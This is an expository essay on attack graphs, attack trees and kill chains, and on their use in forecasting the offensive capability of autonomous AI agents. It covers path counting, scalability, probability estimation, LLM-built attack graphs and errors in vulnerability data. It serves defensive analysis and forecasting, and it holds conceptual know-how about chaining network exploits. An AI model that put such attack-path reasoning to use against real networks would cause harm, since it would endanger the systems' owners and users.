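# Attack graphs as a tool for forecasting autonomous offensive AI agents

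## Attack graphs, planning and the forecasting question

An attack graph is a map of the ways an attacker could combine weaknesses in a computer network, step by step, to reach a goal inside it, such as control of a database. Security researchers have built these maps since the 1990s, mostly so that administrators can decide what to fix first. The maps may also help with a newer problem, forecasting what AI agents will be able to do as attackers. An agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that chooses and carries out many actions without human help. It breaks into a network much as a person does, with each step making the next possible. If a graph contains every series of steps that would work in a given network, forecasters might hope to use it to estimate how many of them an agent could find, and how fast that number will rise as models improve. Whether they can do so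 depends first on what exactly a graph contains.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions, many of them broader than this. The broader ones include weak procedures and internal controls, so a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones would qualify. Attack graphs mostly use the narrower sense because their builders rely on scanning tools and databases of software flaws.

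An *exploit* is an action that uses a vulnerability to gain access or privileges. It works only under certain preconditions. *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2019) sorts these into the software and services on the target, whether the attacker can reach it, and what the attacker can already do. A successful exploit creates new conditions, which can be the preconditions of another exploit. An *exploit chain* is a sequence of attack steps in which each makes the next possible. An attack graph records all the steps possible in one particular network and how they enable each other. An *attack path* is one route through the graph, from the attacker's starting access to the goal, and represents an exploit chain.

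The term "attack graph" goes back at least to 1998, when Phillips and Swiler, two researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, used it in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. They credited the basic idea to a Sandia colleague, Fred Cohen, and noted its close similarity to the "privilege graph" of Marc Dacier and colleagues, which Lallie and colleagues consider the origin of the idea. Phillips and Swiler were concerned that the scanners of the day checked each machine against a list of known problems but showed little about how one problem might lead to another. Their system needed three inputs: templates of generic attacks broken into small steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. A program would use these to build a graph whose nodes are stages of an attack (which machines the attacker has reached, with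 what privileges, and what has changed so far) and whose edges are single actions. Because the program joins steps wherever they fit, a path may combine pieces of several known attacks into one that nobody has described before.

### A network of three machines

As an example, a small invented network has a web server that anyone on the internet can reach, an office computer, and a database server. The attacker starts outside the network with no access and wants full control of the database server. Six steps are possible.

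| Step | Access the attacker needs first | What must be true of the network | Access the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The web server accepts visitors from the internet and has a flaw | Control of the web server |
| 2 | None | The office computer opens outside files in a program with a flaw | Control of the office computer |
| 3 | Control of the web server | The web server can connect to the office computer, whose file sharing has a flaw | Control of the office computer |
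| 4 | Control of the web server | The web server can connect to the database server, whose database program has a flaw | An ordinary account on the database server |
| 5 | Control of the office computer | The office computer holds a saved password for the database server | An ordinary account on the database server |
| 6 | An ordinary account on the database server | The database server's operating system has a flaw | Full control of the database server |

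Each step has two kinds of precondition, and the attacker needs both. For example, an attacker cannot exploit a flaw in the database program without being able to connect to the program.

Three attack paths lead to the goal:

- The attacker breaks into the web server, moves from there to an ordinary account on the database server, and turns that account into full control (steps 1, 4, 6).
- The attacker takes the office computer directly, uses the saved password, and again turns the ordinary account into full control (steps 2, 5, 6).
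- The attacker breaks into the web server, crosses to the office computer, finds the password there, and finishes the same way (steps 1, 3, 5, 6).

The count of three leaves out detours. An attacker might take over the web server, then the office computer from outside, and then continue from the web server without using the office computer. The same six steps give eleven sequences instead of three if we count every sequence that gains new access at each step and ends when the attacker reaches the goal. Both numbers are correct, so anyone who reports a number of exploit chains has to say which sequences count as different.

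### The same example as a planning problem

Planning is a branch of AI much older than language models. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a set of actions with preconditions and effects, and a goal. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the start to the goal. The table above describes such a problem. In the starting state, the attacker has no access and all the facts in the third column are true of the network. The actions are the six steps, with their preconditions in the two middle columns and their effects in the last. The goal is full control of the database server.

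A planner that looks for the shortest plan would return the path through either the web server or the office computer, since both take three steps. It would not return the four-step path unless someone asked it for alternatives. So a plan is a single attack path, while the graph contains all of them.

Sheyner and Wing (2004), in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, found the full set with a different technique, model checking, which tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. They describe the network as a set of states with permitted moves between them and state a rule such as "the intruder never gets full control of this server". The attack graph is the set of all runs that break the rule. Like a planner's actions, the actions in their model have preconditions and effects, which cover both the intruder and the network. Before such tools, teams drew attack graphs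 by hand, and Sheyner and Wing reproduce one by a Sandia team that would cover a whiteboard from floor to ceiling.

Sheyner and Wing guarantee that the graph contains every attack that is possible in the model of the network, and no others. The model's accuracy depends on its data, so if nobody has entered a vulnerability, the graph shows no steps that exploit it.

Basic planning also simplifies the attacker's task. Every action succeeds whenever its preconditions hold, and the planner has the whole table from the start, including the saved password that a real intruder would have to come across. Many attack-graph methods add monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker never loses access or privileges already gained. In the example, an attacker who moves on to the office computer keeps control of the web server permanently. A real attacker might crash the server, or an administrator might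 notice the intrusion and shut the attacker out. Phillips and Swiler allowed for steps that change the network to the attacker's disadvantage, such as one that cuts a connection, but excluding such steps makes large graphs far easier to compute.

### Attack trees and stage lists

People often confuse attack graphs with attack trees, including in published research. Lallie and colleagues reviewed more than 180 published diagrams of both kinds and found over seventy different ways of drawing an attack graph alone. They also found several papers that used the two names interchangeably. The useful distinction between the two is what each diagram represents.

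An attack tree breaks one goal down into the ways of achieving it. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, popularized the method, although Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, trace it to the "threat logic trees" that Jonathan Weiss published in 1991. In Schneier's example, the goal at the root is to open a safe, and the branches below it are to pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, but some other branches require everything below them. For example, to learn the combination by eavesdropping, a thief has to listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. The analyst assigns a value, such as a cost, to each of the lowest entries and works upwards. A set of alternatives costs as much as its cheapest member, and a set of joint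 requirements costs the sum of its members.

An attack tree doesn't have to involve a network, or even a computer, so it can include bribery and blackmail, which attack graphs built from software data normally leave out. But each goal needs its own tree. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (Konsta, Spiga and colleagues, 2023) points out that a graph can have several goals and can contain loops, which a tree cannot. The three-machine network can be drawn as a tree with full control of the database server at its root, but the break-in at the web server then appears twice, once as the way to the database and once as a way to the office computer. Someone who cared about the office computer for its own sake would have to draw a second tree.

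Stage lists are more general still. The best known is the cyber kill chain, which divides an intrusion into seven phases in a fixed order: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing an exploit into something deliverable), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Lockheed Martin analysts Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) adapted it from military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. Defenders can match their tools to each phase, and the analysts argue that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary."

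That claim is about a single attempt. In the three-machine network, a defender who blocks the move from the web server to the database server stops one path and leaves two open. The kill chain can't show this, because it groups movement between machines inside the target with theft and sabotage in its last phase. Most of the structure in the example would be lost.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by the American non-profit MITRE, is much more detailed. It separates tactics, the reasons for an action, from techniques, the ways of carrying it out. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no order and an intrusion need not include all of them. The material comes mainly from public reports of incidents. The October 2026 edition has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). It adds techniques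 that use AI and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

Much work on AI risk uses stage lists because they require no description of any network and give researchers common headings for comparing models. But an agent that can carry out a hundred techniques may be able to use only three of them in a particular company, and those three may not connect. A stage list does not record these connections, which are needed to count attack chains.

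### Whether, how many and how likely

An attack graph might inform a forecast by showing whether an attacker can reach a goal, by how many paths, and with what probability. Answering each of these questions takes more information than answering the one before.

**Whether** the attacker can reach the goal is the easiest question to settle. In the example the answer is yes, but it becomes no if the administrator repairs the last flaw on the database server, because every path ends there. Sheyner and Wing use this to help defenders by looking for the smallest set of steps whose removal cuts every path. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard in general, so they use approximations. A no is the more useful answer for a forecaster because, if the data are complete, it means that no agent can get through, however good it is. A yes means only that a sufficiently capable attacker would succeed,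 and it doesn't show whether a novice could do it or only the best team in the world.

The number of paths seems closer to what is needed to forecast exploit chains, but it depends heavily on the counting rule, as the eleven sequences and three paths in the example show. On larger networks, the number also grows so quickly that the graph itself becomes difficult to compute. Early evidence also suggests that the count is a poor measure of security. Phillips and Swiler report on experiments by Rodolphe Ortalo and colleagues with a privilege graph built from 13 major Unix vulnerabilities. Ortalo's group compared several measures and judged the average effort an attacker needs to reach the target more useful than either the number of paths or the length of the shortest one. However, they could not always compute that average, even for fairly small graphs.

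More basically, a count can mislead because paths can share a step. All three paths in the example depend on the last step, so an agent that cannot perform it will complete none of them. Adding a hundred more ways to reach an ordinary account on the database server would not help it.

Estimating how likely the attacker is to succeed requires a number for every step. Phillips and Swiler assign each edge of the graph a probability of success, a cost or a time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Replacing each probability with its negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the path most likely to succeed becomes the shortest path, which standard algorithms can find quickly.

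Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has a 50 percent chance of working and that the attacker tries each once. The two short paths then have a probability of 12.5 percent each, and the long one 6.25 percent. The probability of reaching the goal by any route is about 23 percent. Adding the three path probabilities gives 31 percent, which is too high because the paths share steps and the sum counts the same successes more than once.

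Even that assumes the steps are independent, and real steps often are not. An agent that fails at the flaw in the web server may fail at the flaw in the database program for the same reason. Kordy and colleagues note that costs pass up an attack tree by simple rules, while probabilities require extra assumptions, for example that all the basic steps are independent. Phillips and Swiler expected their numbers to be too inaccurate to justify singling out one best path, so they recommended looking at all the paths that come close to it.

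### What a forecast about agents would need

Most obviously, the graph lacks success rates for a particular agent. The 1998 design could include them, because it takes an attacker profile as an input and uses it to weight each edge, so a novice and an expert facing the same network get different numbers. In principle, the profile could describe a specific AI model. Phillips and Swiler suggested three sources for the numbers: expert judgement, records of how often attacks occur, and experiments, including test networks that anyone on the internet could try to attack. Experiments are the most promising source for an AI agent, because researchers can run the same agent many times on the same step.

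The rates would have to include the work of finding a step as well as carrying it out. The agent has to search for the saved password that the graph shows on the office computer, and it may spend its effort somewhere else. Phillips and Swiler saw a version of this problem and proposed simulating attackers who try a branch, get stuck, back up and try another. They contrasted these with attackers who choose each move using some estimate of the distance left to the goal. Two agents could be equally good at carrying out every step and still complete very different numbers of paths if one of them explores badly.

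A forecaster also needs to know how success rates change from one model to the next. If the chance of success at every step in the example rises from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of reaching the goal rises from 23 to 87 percent, even though the network is the same. The number of available paths can also jump. Suppose an older agent never finds and uses the saved password. Phillips and Swiler generally leave out edges with zero probability, so this agent's graph contains only the direct path from the web server to the database server. A newer agent that succeeds with the password even occasionally has all three paths. On another network, the same improvement might add no paths, or thousands. A trend in the number of paths therefore reflects both progress in the models and the layout of the networks, and a forecaster would have to measure the two separately.

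Someone then has to compare the forecast with what happens. Phillips and Swiler had consulted security experts, who thought the approach could work for large organisations, but they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size. One break-in is not enough for this comparison, because it is compatible with a forecast of either 5 or 87 percent. If 23 percent is right, twenty independent attempts by the same agent should produce about five successes, though two or eight would not be very surprising. The agent's paths also matter, because the graph would be wrong if the agent succeeded five times out of twenty by a route the graph did not include, even though the success rate matched the forecast.

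## How large an attack graph can be built and analysed

Company networks are much larger than the three-machine example. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) cites estimates that the average corporate network has thousands of machines, each with between 2 and 11 vulnerabilities. Programs can now build attack graphs for networks of this size, mainly because researchers found a way to record each step once instead of once for every situation in which it might happen. Analysing the finished graph is harder. A program may build a graph in seconds but be unable to list all its paths or calculate exactly how likely an attacker is to reach the goal.

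### State explosion

The first programs that drew attack graphs enumerated states, so each node described the entire network at one moment. If n yes-or-no facts describe the network, there can be up to 2ⁿ states, because each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Researchers call this growth state explosion. Thirty facts allow about a billion states, and a hundred allow more than 10³⁰.

An attacker usually can't reach every combination of access. In the three-machine example, four kinds of access make 16 combinations, but only ten can occur because some kinds of access depend on others. The worst case is when no weakness depends on another. Suppose an attacker can break into any of ten machines directly from the internet. A state-based graph needs 1,024 nodes to cover every combination of captured machines, and 3,628,800 routes (10 × 9 × 8 × ... × 1) lead from the first node to the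 last. All these routes consist of the same ten break-ins in a different order. Muñoz-González and colleagues count such duplicates and the number of states among the main shortcomings of state-based graphs.

Sheyner and Wing report that the running time of their generator grows only in proportion to the size of the graph it produces. The generator is slow because the graphs are large, so a better search algorithm would not help much.

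### Monotonicity and its cost

In 2002 Paul Ammann, Duminda Wijesekera and Saket Kaushik proposed assuming monotonicity to get around the problem. Sheyner and Wing restate this assumption as two rules. A condition that becomes true stays true, and no step may require a condition to be false.

Under these rules a program can keep a single list of everything the attacker could have obtained so far, instead of tracking combinations. The list starts with the facts that hold at the beginning. The program goes through all the possible steps, adds the results of every step whose preconditions are already on the list, and repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. Because nothing leaves the list, every pass except the last adds at least one fact, so a network with n facts needs at most n + 1 passes. With 1,000 facts and 5,000 possible steps, the program makes at most about five million checks, which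 an ordinary computer can do in moments, whereas a program that enumerated states could have to go through up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

The result is a *logical* attack graph, in which each node is a single fact or a single step. Arrows run from facts to the steps that need them, and from steps to the facts they produce. Representing the ten independent machines now takes ten steps and ten new facts instead of 1,024 states.

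The best-known program of this kind is the open-source MulVAL. It describes the network in Datalog, a simple logic language of facts and rules. A rule might be that an attacker who can connect to a machine's login service and has a valid password for it gains an account there. *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols and Modern IT Networks* (Stan, Bitton and colleagues, 2019) attributes MulVAL's speed to its logic engine, which stores every fact it derives and never derives the same one twice. The number of possible facts is polynomial in the size of the network, meaning that it grows like a fixed power such as n² or n³, so the running time is polynomial too.

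NetSPA, developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, shrinks the graph more by letting machines share nodes. If 1,000 machines can all connect to the same 1,000 targets, a graph with an arrow for each pair needs a million arrows. Only 2,000 are needed when every machine points to one shared node and that node points to every target.

*A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning and Attack Graphs* (Cody, 2022) lists the growth rates of the main methods, taken from an earlier survey. The table includes TVA (topological vulnerability analysis), another method that relies on monotonicity. The table's last three columns give the value of each formula, not predicted node counts, which also depend on factors such as the number of vulnerabilities per machine.

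| Method | Growth with n machines | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State enumeration | 2ⁿ | 1,024 | about 10³⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ |
| TVA | n³ | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| MulVAL | n² | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| NetSPA | n log n | 33 | 664 | 9,966 |

In exchange for this speed, the graph cannot show an attacker losing anything. In one of Sheyner and Wing's examples, the break-in at the web server also shuts down the web service that made it possible. Their model records this, but in a monotonic model the service keeps running, so any later step that needs it still looks possible. Monotonic models also ban negative preconditions, so they cannot include a step that works only while nobody has raised the alarm. Sheyner and Wing add that monotonic methods can answer only simple questions of the form "can this bad thing ever happen?" Model checking can be extended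 to questions about whether a service survives an attack, such as whether every cheque paid in at a bank eventually clears.

These omissions can only make the graph overestimate what an attacker can do. Deleting every loss and every negative precondition from a realistic model preserves all the attacks that worked before and adds some that were impossible. So if the simplified graph shows no way to reach the goal, the detailed model has none either. An attack that the simplified graph allows may still fail in reality, and an agent that often crashes machines or sets off alarms would do worse than the graph suggests.

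Researchers disagree about how much the monotonicity assumption matters. Muñoz-González and colleagues accept that it doesn't always hold but consider it reasonable in most cases. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* describes monotonic methods as "unable to represent real-world situations" and offers a compromise that scales better than model checking and can express more than those methods. The assumption seems fairly safe for deciding whether a goal is out of reach. It is riskier for counting exploit chains, because a monotonic graph may include chains in which one step removes a condition that a later step needs.

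*A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* discards even more, keeping only "good" attack paths instead of all possible ones. It argues that attack graphs grow exponentially, so a practical tool has to accept imperfect answers, even if administrators sometimes choose the wrong repair as a result. Cody similarly argues that a program learning to attack by trial and error usually needs a few realistic paths, so building every path first means solving a larger problem than necessary. Leaving out paths is sensible for someone who wants to break into or fix a network, but a forecaster counting how many chains exist would get too low a number.

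### Counting paths

Even a small logical graph can contain a very large number of paths. If a network has 20 layers, one behind another, and an attacker can get through each layer in either of two ways, the graph has only 40 steps. A path consists of one choice per layer, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths. A program can calculate this total instantly by multiplying, but testing an AI agent on every path would take more than a million trials.

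The number of paths is therefore a strange measure of progress. An older agent that can perform only one of the two steps in each layer has a single path to the goal. A newer agent that can perform all 40 steps has twice as many steps available but about a million times as many paths. If every layer also had a third, more difficult step, an agent that could perform all 60 would have about 3.5 billion paths. But an agent that can perform 38 of the original 40 steps has no path if the two it can't perform are in the same layer. A chart of path counts over time would show sudden jumps even if the agents' skills improved steadily.

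As in the three-machine example, the total also depends on which paths count as different:

- **Order.** If the attacker has to capture all ten independent machines, there are 3,628,800 exploit chains if order matters and one if it doesn't.
- **Overlap.** In the layered network, two paths can share 19 of their 20 steps and still count separately. If we count only paths that have no steps in common, the total falls from 1,048,576 to two.
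- **Detail.** Someone might draw each layer as a single step, "get through this layer". The graph then has 20 steps and one path.

A defender who wants to know how many separate ways in there are might count only paths that share no steps, while a researcher studying the variety of an agent's attacks might count every combination. A full definition of a distinct path would specify the start, the goal, the size of a step, and how to treat reordering, overlap and detours.

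An attack graph's size can also change without any change in the attacker. Sheyner and Wing tried their toolkit on a test network of five machines and got a graph with 19 nodes, 28 edges and 20 paths. Adding a firewall rule that blocked outside connections to one program on the target machine reduced the graph to 7 nodes, 6 edges and 2 paths. A second firewall rule removed the remaining two paths.

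### Choosing which steps to block

*Scalable Security Model Generation and Analysis Using k-importance Measures* (2013) explains that programs can generate graph-based models of large networks, but evaluating the models does not scale. The two best-known difficulties are finding the cheapest defence and calculating the attacker's chance of success.

In the simplest version of the problem, the cheapest defence is the smallest set of steps that includes at least one from every attack path, so that removing them cuts every path. Sheyner and Wing translate this into a standard computer science problem, the minimum hitting set, and classify it as NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

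Standard algorithms quickly find the smallest number of arrows to cut, which would also give the fewest steps to prevent if each arrow stood for a different step. But in a state-based graph the same step can appear on hundreds of arrows, and preventing it removes all of them at once. The cut with the fewest arrows may therefore require preventing more steps than another cut would.

A common approximation picks whichever step would block the most remaining paths, then repeats until none are left. The resulting set blocks every path but may be larger than necessary. In one of Sheyner and Wing's examples, a graph of 362 states, the toolkit found a single step whose removal emptied the graph. Without this guidance, removing one step left 213 states, and removing another left 66.

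A step that every path needs is also a good one to test an agent on.

### Calculating the chance of success

Adding up the path probabilities somewhat overestimated the attacker's chance of success in the three-machine network. The error is far larger in the layered network. Suppose each of its 40 steps has a 50 percent chance of working, independently of the others. Each path then has about a one in a million chance of working. There are about a million paths, and their probabilities add up to exactly 100 percent. The true chance of reaching the goal is 0.3 percent, because the attacker must get through 20 layers in a row and has a 75 percent chance at each one, failing only if both options fail.

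That calculation is short only because the layers are separate. In a real network, one captured machine may help the attacker along several routes that meet again later, so a program has to track which successes occur together. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain events and assigns each a probability given the events it depends on. Here the events are the attacker's gains, such as control of a particular machine.

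Calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, so it is at least as difficult as the blocking problem. According to Muñoz-González and colleagues, exact methods can handle medium-sized attack graphs of roughly 100 to 1,000 nodes, but work least well on graphs dense with paths. An average corporate network would exceed that limit. Bayesian networks also can't contain cycles, which occur in attack graphs when control of one machine leads to another and back again. Monotonicity removes many of these cycles, but some remain and need separate treatment.

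Muñoz-González and colleagues propose an approximate method, loopy belief propagation. The program passes numerical estimates between neighbouring nodes and updates them until the values settle. The answer is exact if only one route connects any two nodes, but with several routes the program can count the same evidence more than once, which introduces errors. The researchers tested the method on artificial attack graphs with thousands of nodes. Running time rose in proportion to the number of nodes, and the typical (root mean squared) error was below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Approximate calculation is also NP-hard, so these results don't guarantee good performance on every graph.

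They defend the approximation by pointing out that administrators mainly use the probabilities to rank threats, and that the input probabilities are rough estimates anyway. This is convincing for administrators, but a forecaster needs the actual number. An error of 0.03 (3 percentage points) is minor for an event with even odds, but it is about ten times the 0.3 percent chance in the layered network, and long exploit chains often have chances this small.

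Their model also assumes that every attacker has the same chance of exploiting a given vulnerability, and that the chance for one vulnerability doesn't affect the chance for another. They suggest using a different set of probabilities for each type of attacker, much like Phillips and Swiler's attacker profiles.

### Measured sizes and run times

Published measurements show the same contrast between the methods. According to Stan and colleagues, Sheyner's group needed two hours in 2002 to build a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges for a network with five machines and eight exploits. In 2004 Sheyner and Wing reported preliminary results in which a library of 30 attack actions produced graphs of more than 300 nodes and 3,000 edges in a few minutes. They said automated analysis is essential for graphs this large.

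Logical graphs were soon built for much larger networks. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, extended MulVAL and generated graphs for networks of 1,000 machines on a Pentium 4 computer with one gigabyte of memory. Every machine could contact every other, giving about a million connections. NetSPA's developers ran field trials on networks of up to 3,400 machines and simulations with more than 40,000.

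Comparing these figures directly would be misleading, since the computers differed and nodes don't mean the same thing in every graph. But most of the rise from five machines to tens of thousands came from recording less information in each graph. Faster hardware can't explain an increase that large within a few years.

In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) returned to state-based graphs to see how large a graph modern hardware could handle. Their network had 150 computers, a fifth of them vulnerable. An attacker from the internet could break into any of several servers and then use each one to attack the workstations behind it. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges and took up 13.5 gigabytes.

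A few vulnerable computers can produce millions of states because the possibilities multiply. If a server has two vulnerable workstations behind it, the attacker may have captured nothing, the server alone, the server and either workstation, or all three, which makes five possibilities. Two such groups have 25 combinations between them, and nine groups, or 27 computers, have almost two million.

Li and Hale divided the work of building a graph among the computers of a cluster. With two computers running 40 threads each, the job took 137 seconds. Doubling the number of threads roughly halved the time spent exploring states, but adding a third and fourth computer made the whole job slower. Each computer builds part of the graph, and one then collects the parts and removes duplicates. Even with two computers, this merging took 69 seconds, about half the total. Users who can leave the graph in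 pieces would avoid this delay. A cluster also has more memory than a single computer.

Hardware can't keep up with exponential growth for long, though. Each additional vulnerable machine that the attacker can capture independently of the rest doubles the number of states, so doubling the memory makes room for about one more such machine.

### Graphs drawn by language models

All these programs need facts about the network in a fixed format and a rule for every kind of attack. Writing the rules takes expertise. For example, MulVAL's standard rules did not cover attacks on network protocols or on wireless and industrial connections, so Stan and colleagues wrote new ones. Several groups have now tried using language models for some or all of this work.

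The easiest version of the task is to graph an attack that has already happened. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gave five language models the logs of five completed security exercises and compared the resulting graphs with those drawn by human professionals. The models generally found 70 to 90 percent of the key nodes in the experts' graphs. The models took less than a minute per exercise, while the experts took 30 to 90 minutes.

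These graphs were small, with 7 to 14 nodes in the experts' versions and 4 to 14 in the models'. The models often left out finer details, especially from the reconnaissance stage, and in one exercise GPT-4o missed the central vulnerability. In the most complex exercise, the expert marked two nodes as vulnerable, while two of the models marked four, some of which were only parts of the final report. The same model can also produce different graphs from the same log, so any count of paths could vary between runs. Because the logs record only what someone did, the graphs leave out untried routes that a full attack graph would include.

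Predicting an attack is harder. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had eight language models work out how someone could hack a car, given a description of its electronics. The models could draw on a database built from 12,786 vulnerability records and 140 documents about past incidents. The four test cases were well-documented hacks of a Jeep, a Mercedes, a Nissan and a BMW. For each case, the researchers removed that hack from the database and hid the car's make and model. Each language model produced ten graphs per car, 320 in all.

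Of these graphs, 76.9 percent contained at least one invented element, such as a vulnerability identifier or communication protocol that doesn't exist. The share ranged from 52.5 percent for GPT-5.2 to 95 percent for Qwen3-Coder. On average, each graph contained 1.74 invented elements.

The damage from an invented detail depends on where it is in the graph. A false identifier attached to a real flaw doesn't change the graph's structure, but if a model invented a third way through one layer of the 20-layer network, it would add more than half a million false paths.

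Pi and colleagues also scored how far each attack would work before it broke down, counting everything after the first broken step as a failure. The three proprietary models averaged 59 out of 100, and the five open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 39. The models correctly or partly covered the initial break-in 95 percent of the time and the final effect on the car 99 percent of the time, but execution, the stage where the attacker gets code to run on the car's computers, only 15 percent of the time. That stage depends on the particular car's software, so general knowledge of car hacking isn't enough.

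The exact percentages are less certain than they look because a language model graded the graphs, and that model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was also one of the eight being compared. Two other models regraded half of the graphs and largely agreed on the scores (correlations between 0.74 and 0.84). This agreement supports the ranking of the models more than it supports the figure of 76.9 percent.

The database made almost no difference to the scores for working attacks, which averaged 46.6 with it and 47.8 without it. The models must have relied mostly on what they had learned in training, possibly including public reports of the same four hacks. If so, they may do worse on a car that nobody has hacked. But all eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may invent less.

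In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) give the language model a smaller role. It writes rules in advance, which people then inspect. For each target, ordinary scanning tools supply the facts, and MulVAL combines them with the rules to build the graph. The language model isn't used at this stage, so every step on a path can be traced to a scanner's finding or a rule.

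A system that uses MulVAL took a median of 24.9 seconds per puzzle on 54 web security puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a small website to find a hidden piece of text. MulVAL's reasoning took only 2.7 seconds of this, and scanning took much longer.

The system produced a graph with a path to the goal for each of the 54 puzzles, but in 24 of them no path included any of the kinds of flaw that a solver needs to exploit. The graphs covered all the necessary kinds in 28 puzzles and half of them in the other two. Four puzzles required two different kinds of flaw, which makes them the closest to exploit chains, and the graph included both kinds for only one of these four.

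On average, 83.9 percent of the paths in a graph involved none of the necessary flaws. Stevanovic and Wachter note that some of these paths might be real alternatives to the official solution, but they did not have an agent try them. If most are false, a count of paths would overstate the number of exploit chains several times. The mistakes could come from scanners that miss a flaw, from the translation of their findings into facts, or from the rules. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes a better language model would prevent.

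## Errors and gaps in vulnerability data

A program can add a software flaw to an attack graph only if someone has found the flaw, published it and described it well enough to match it to a machine. In *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues built attack graphs for seven Windows servers at Kansas State University. A scanner checked the servers every day and listed the identifiers of the flaws it found. Another program used the identifiers to look up in a public database whether an attacker could exploit each flaw over the network and what the attacker would gain. MulVAL then generated the graphs from this information. An error at any of these stages ends up in the graph, however good MulVAL's rules are. In a field test against human attackers, scanner errors spoiled a graph's predictions.

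### What the public data measure

The identifiers come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a system that MITRE runs. It numbers publicly reported flaws so that everyone can tell which flaw a warning or patch refers to. Hundreds of software makers and security organisations can issue these numbers. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST maintains, copies each new record within about an hour, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). NIST's analysts may then "enrich" the record with a severity score and a list of affected product versions. An attack-graph program depends heavily on that list to link the flaw to the software on a particular machine.

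| Source | What it provides | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A number and a short description for a reported flaw | Whether a particular network has the flaw |
| NVD | Affected products and other details, for some CVE records | Flaws that have no CVE number |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | A severity score from 0 to 10 | How likely an attack is, or how likely it is to succeed |
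| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | The probability that someone, somewhere, will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | Whether an attack on a particular machine would succeed |
| Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers have used in real attacks | Attacks that nobody noticed, and flaws that attackers will use later |

People often treat a CVSS score as if it were a probability, perhaps because dividing it by ten gives a number between 0 and 1. The formula shows why this is wrong. In the version that Abraham and Nair (2015), in *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs*, work with, the part of the score that covers exploitability is

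20 × access vector × access complexity × authentication.

For each of the three factors, an analyst chooses a category, such as "reachable over the network", and the standard assigns a number to it. One flaw in Oracle's Java software got 1.0, 0.71 and 0.704. Multiplying these together and then by 20, which puts the result on a ten-point scale, gives 10.0, the maximum. A score of 10 means that the flaw is reachable remotely, simple to exploit and needs no login. The score is not a success rate, so a 5 doesn't mean that half of all attempts work. The overall CVSS score also includes the damage an attack would cause, so a flaw can score high even if it is difficult to exploit.

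Attackers also ignore most flaws. CyberScoop reported that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found that attackers had used only 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1 percent. EPSS takes this into account because it estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw, but an attack graph needs the probability that an attempt will succeed. A flaw may have a low EPSS score because few attackers care about the product, even if an agent that tried to exploit it would almost always succeed.

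### Disagreements, duplicates and missing details

Analysts often score the same flaw differently, and an analyst who scores it twice sometimes gives two different scores. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found inconsistent ratings even for some of the most common kinds of flaw. When 59 of the participants later rated the same flaws again, 68 percent gave different severity ratings.

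Classifying a flaw is nearly as hard as scoring it. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/10/2026* (2026) compares the weakness types that NIST and VulnCheck chose for a sample of about 40 records. They agreed 59.5 percent of the time. The sample is small, and some of the mismatches were minor, such as when NIST preferred a more specific category. But a program that picks its attack rules by weakness type could still add the wrong step to an attack graph.

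Even the number of flaws depends partly on convention. The blogger Jericho, who has long worked on vulnerability databases, notes that one person may see a report as a single flaw, another as two, and a third as a duplicate of an old one. Jericho (2026) also describes researchers who "farm" CVE numbers by collecting several for the same flaw, often in hobby software that no business is likely to use. Such duplicates hardly affect the attack graph of a company that doesn't run the software, but they inflate any forecast that uses the total number of CVEs to measure attackers' opportunities.

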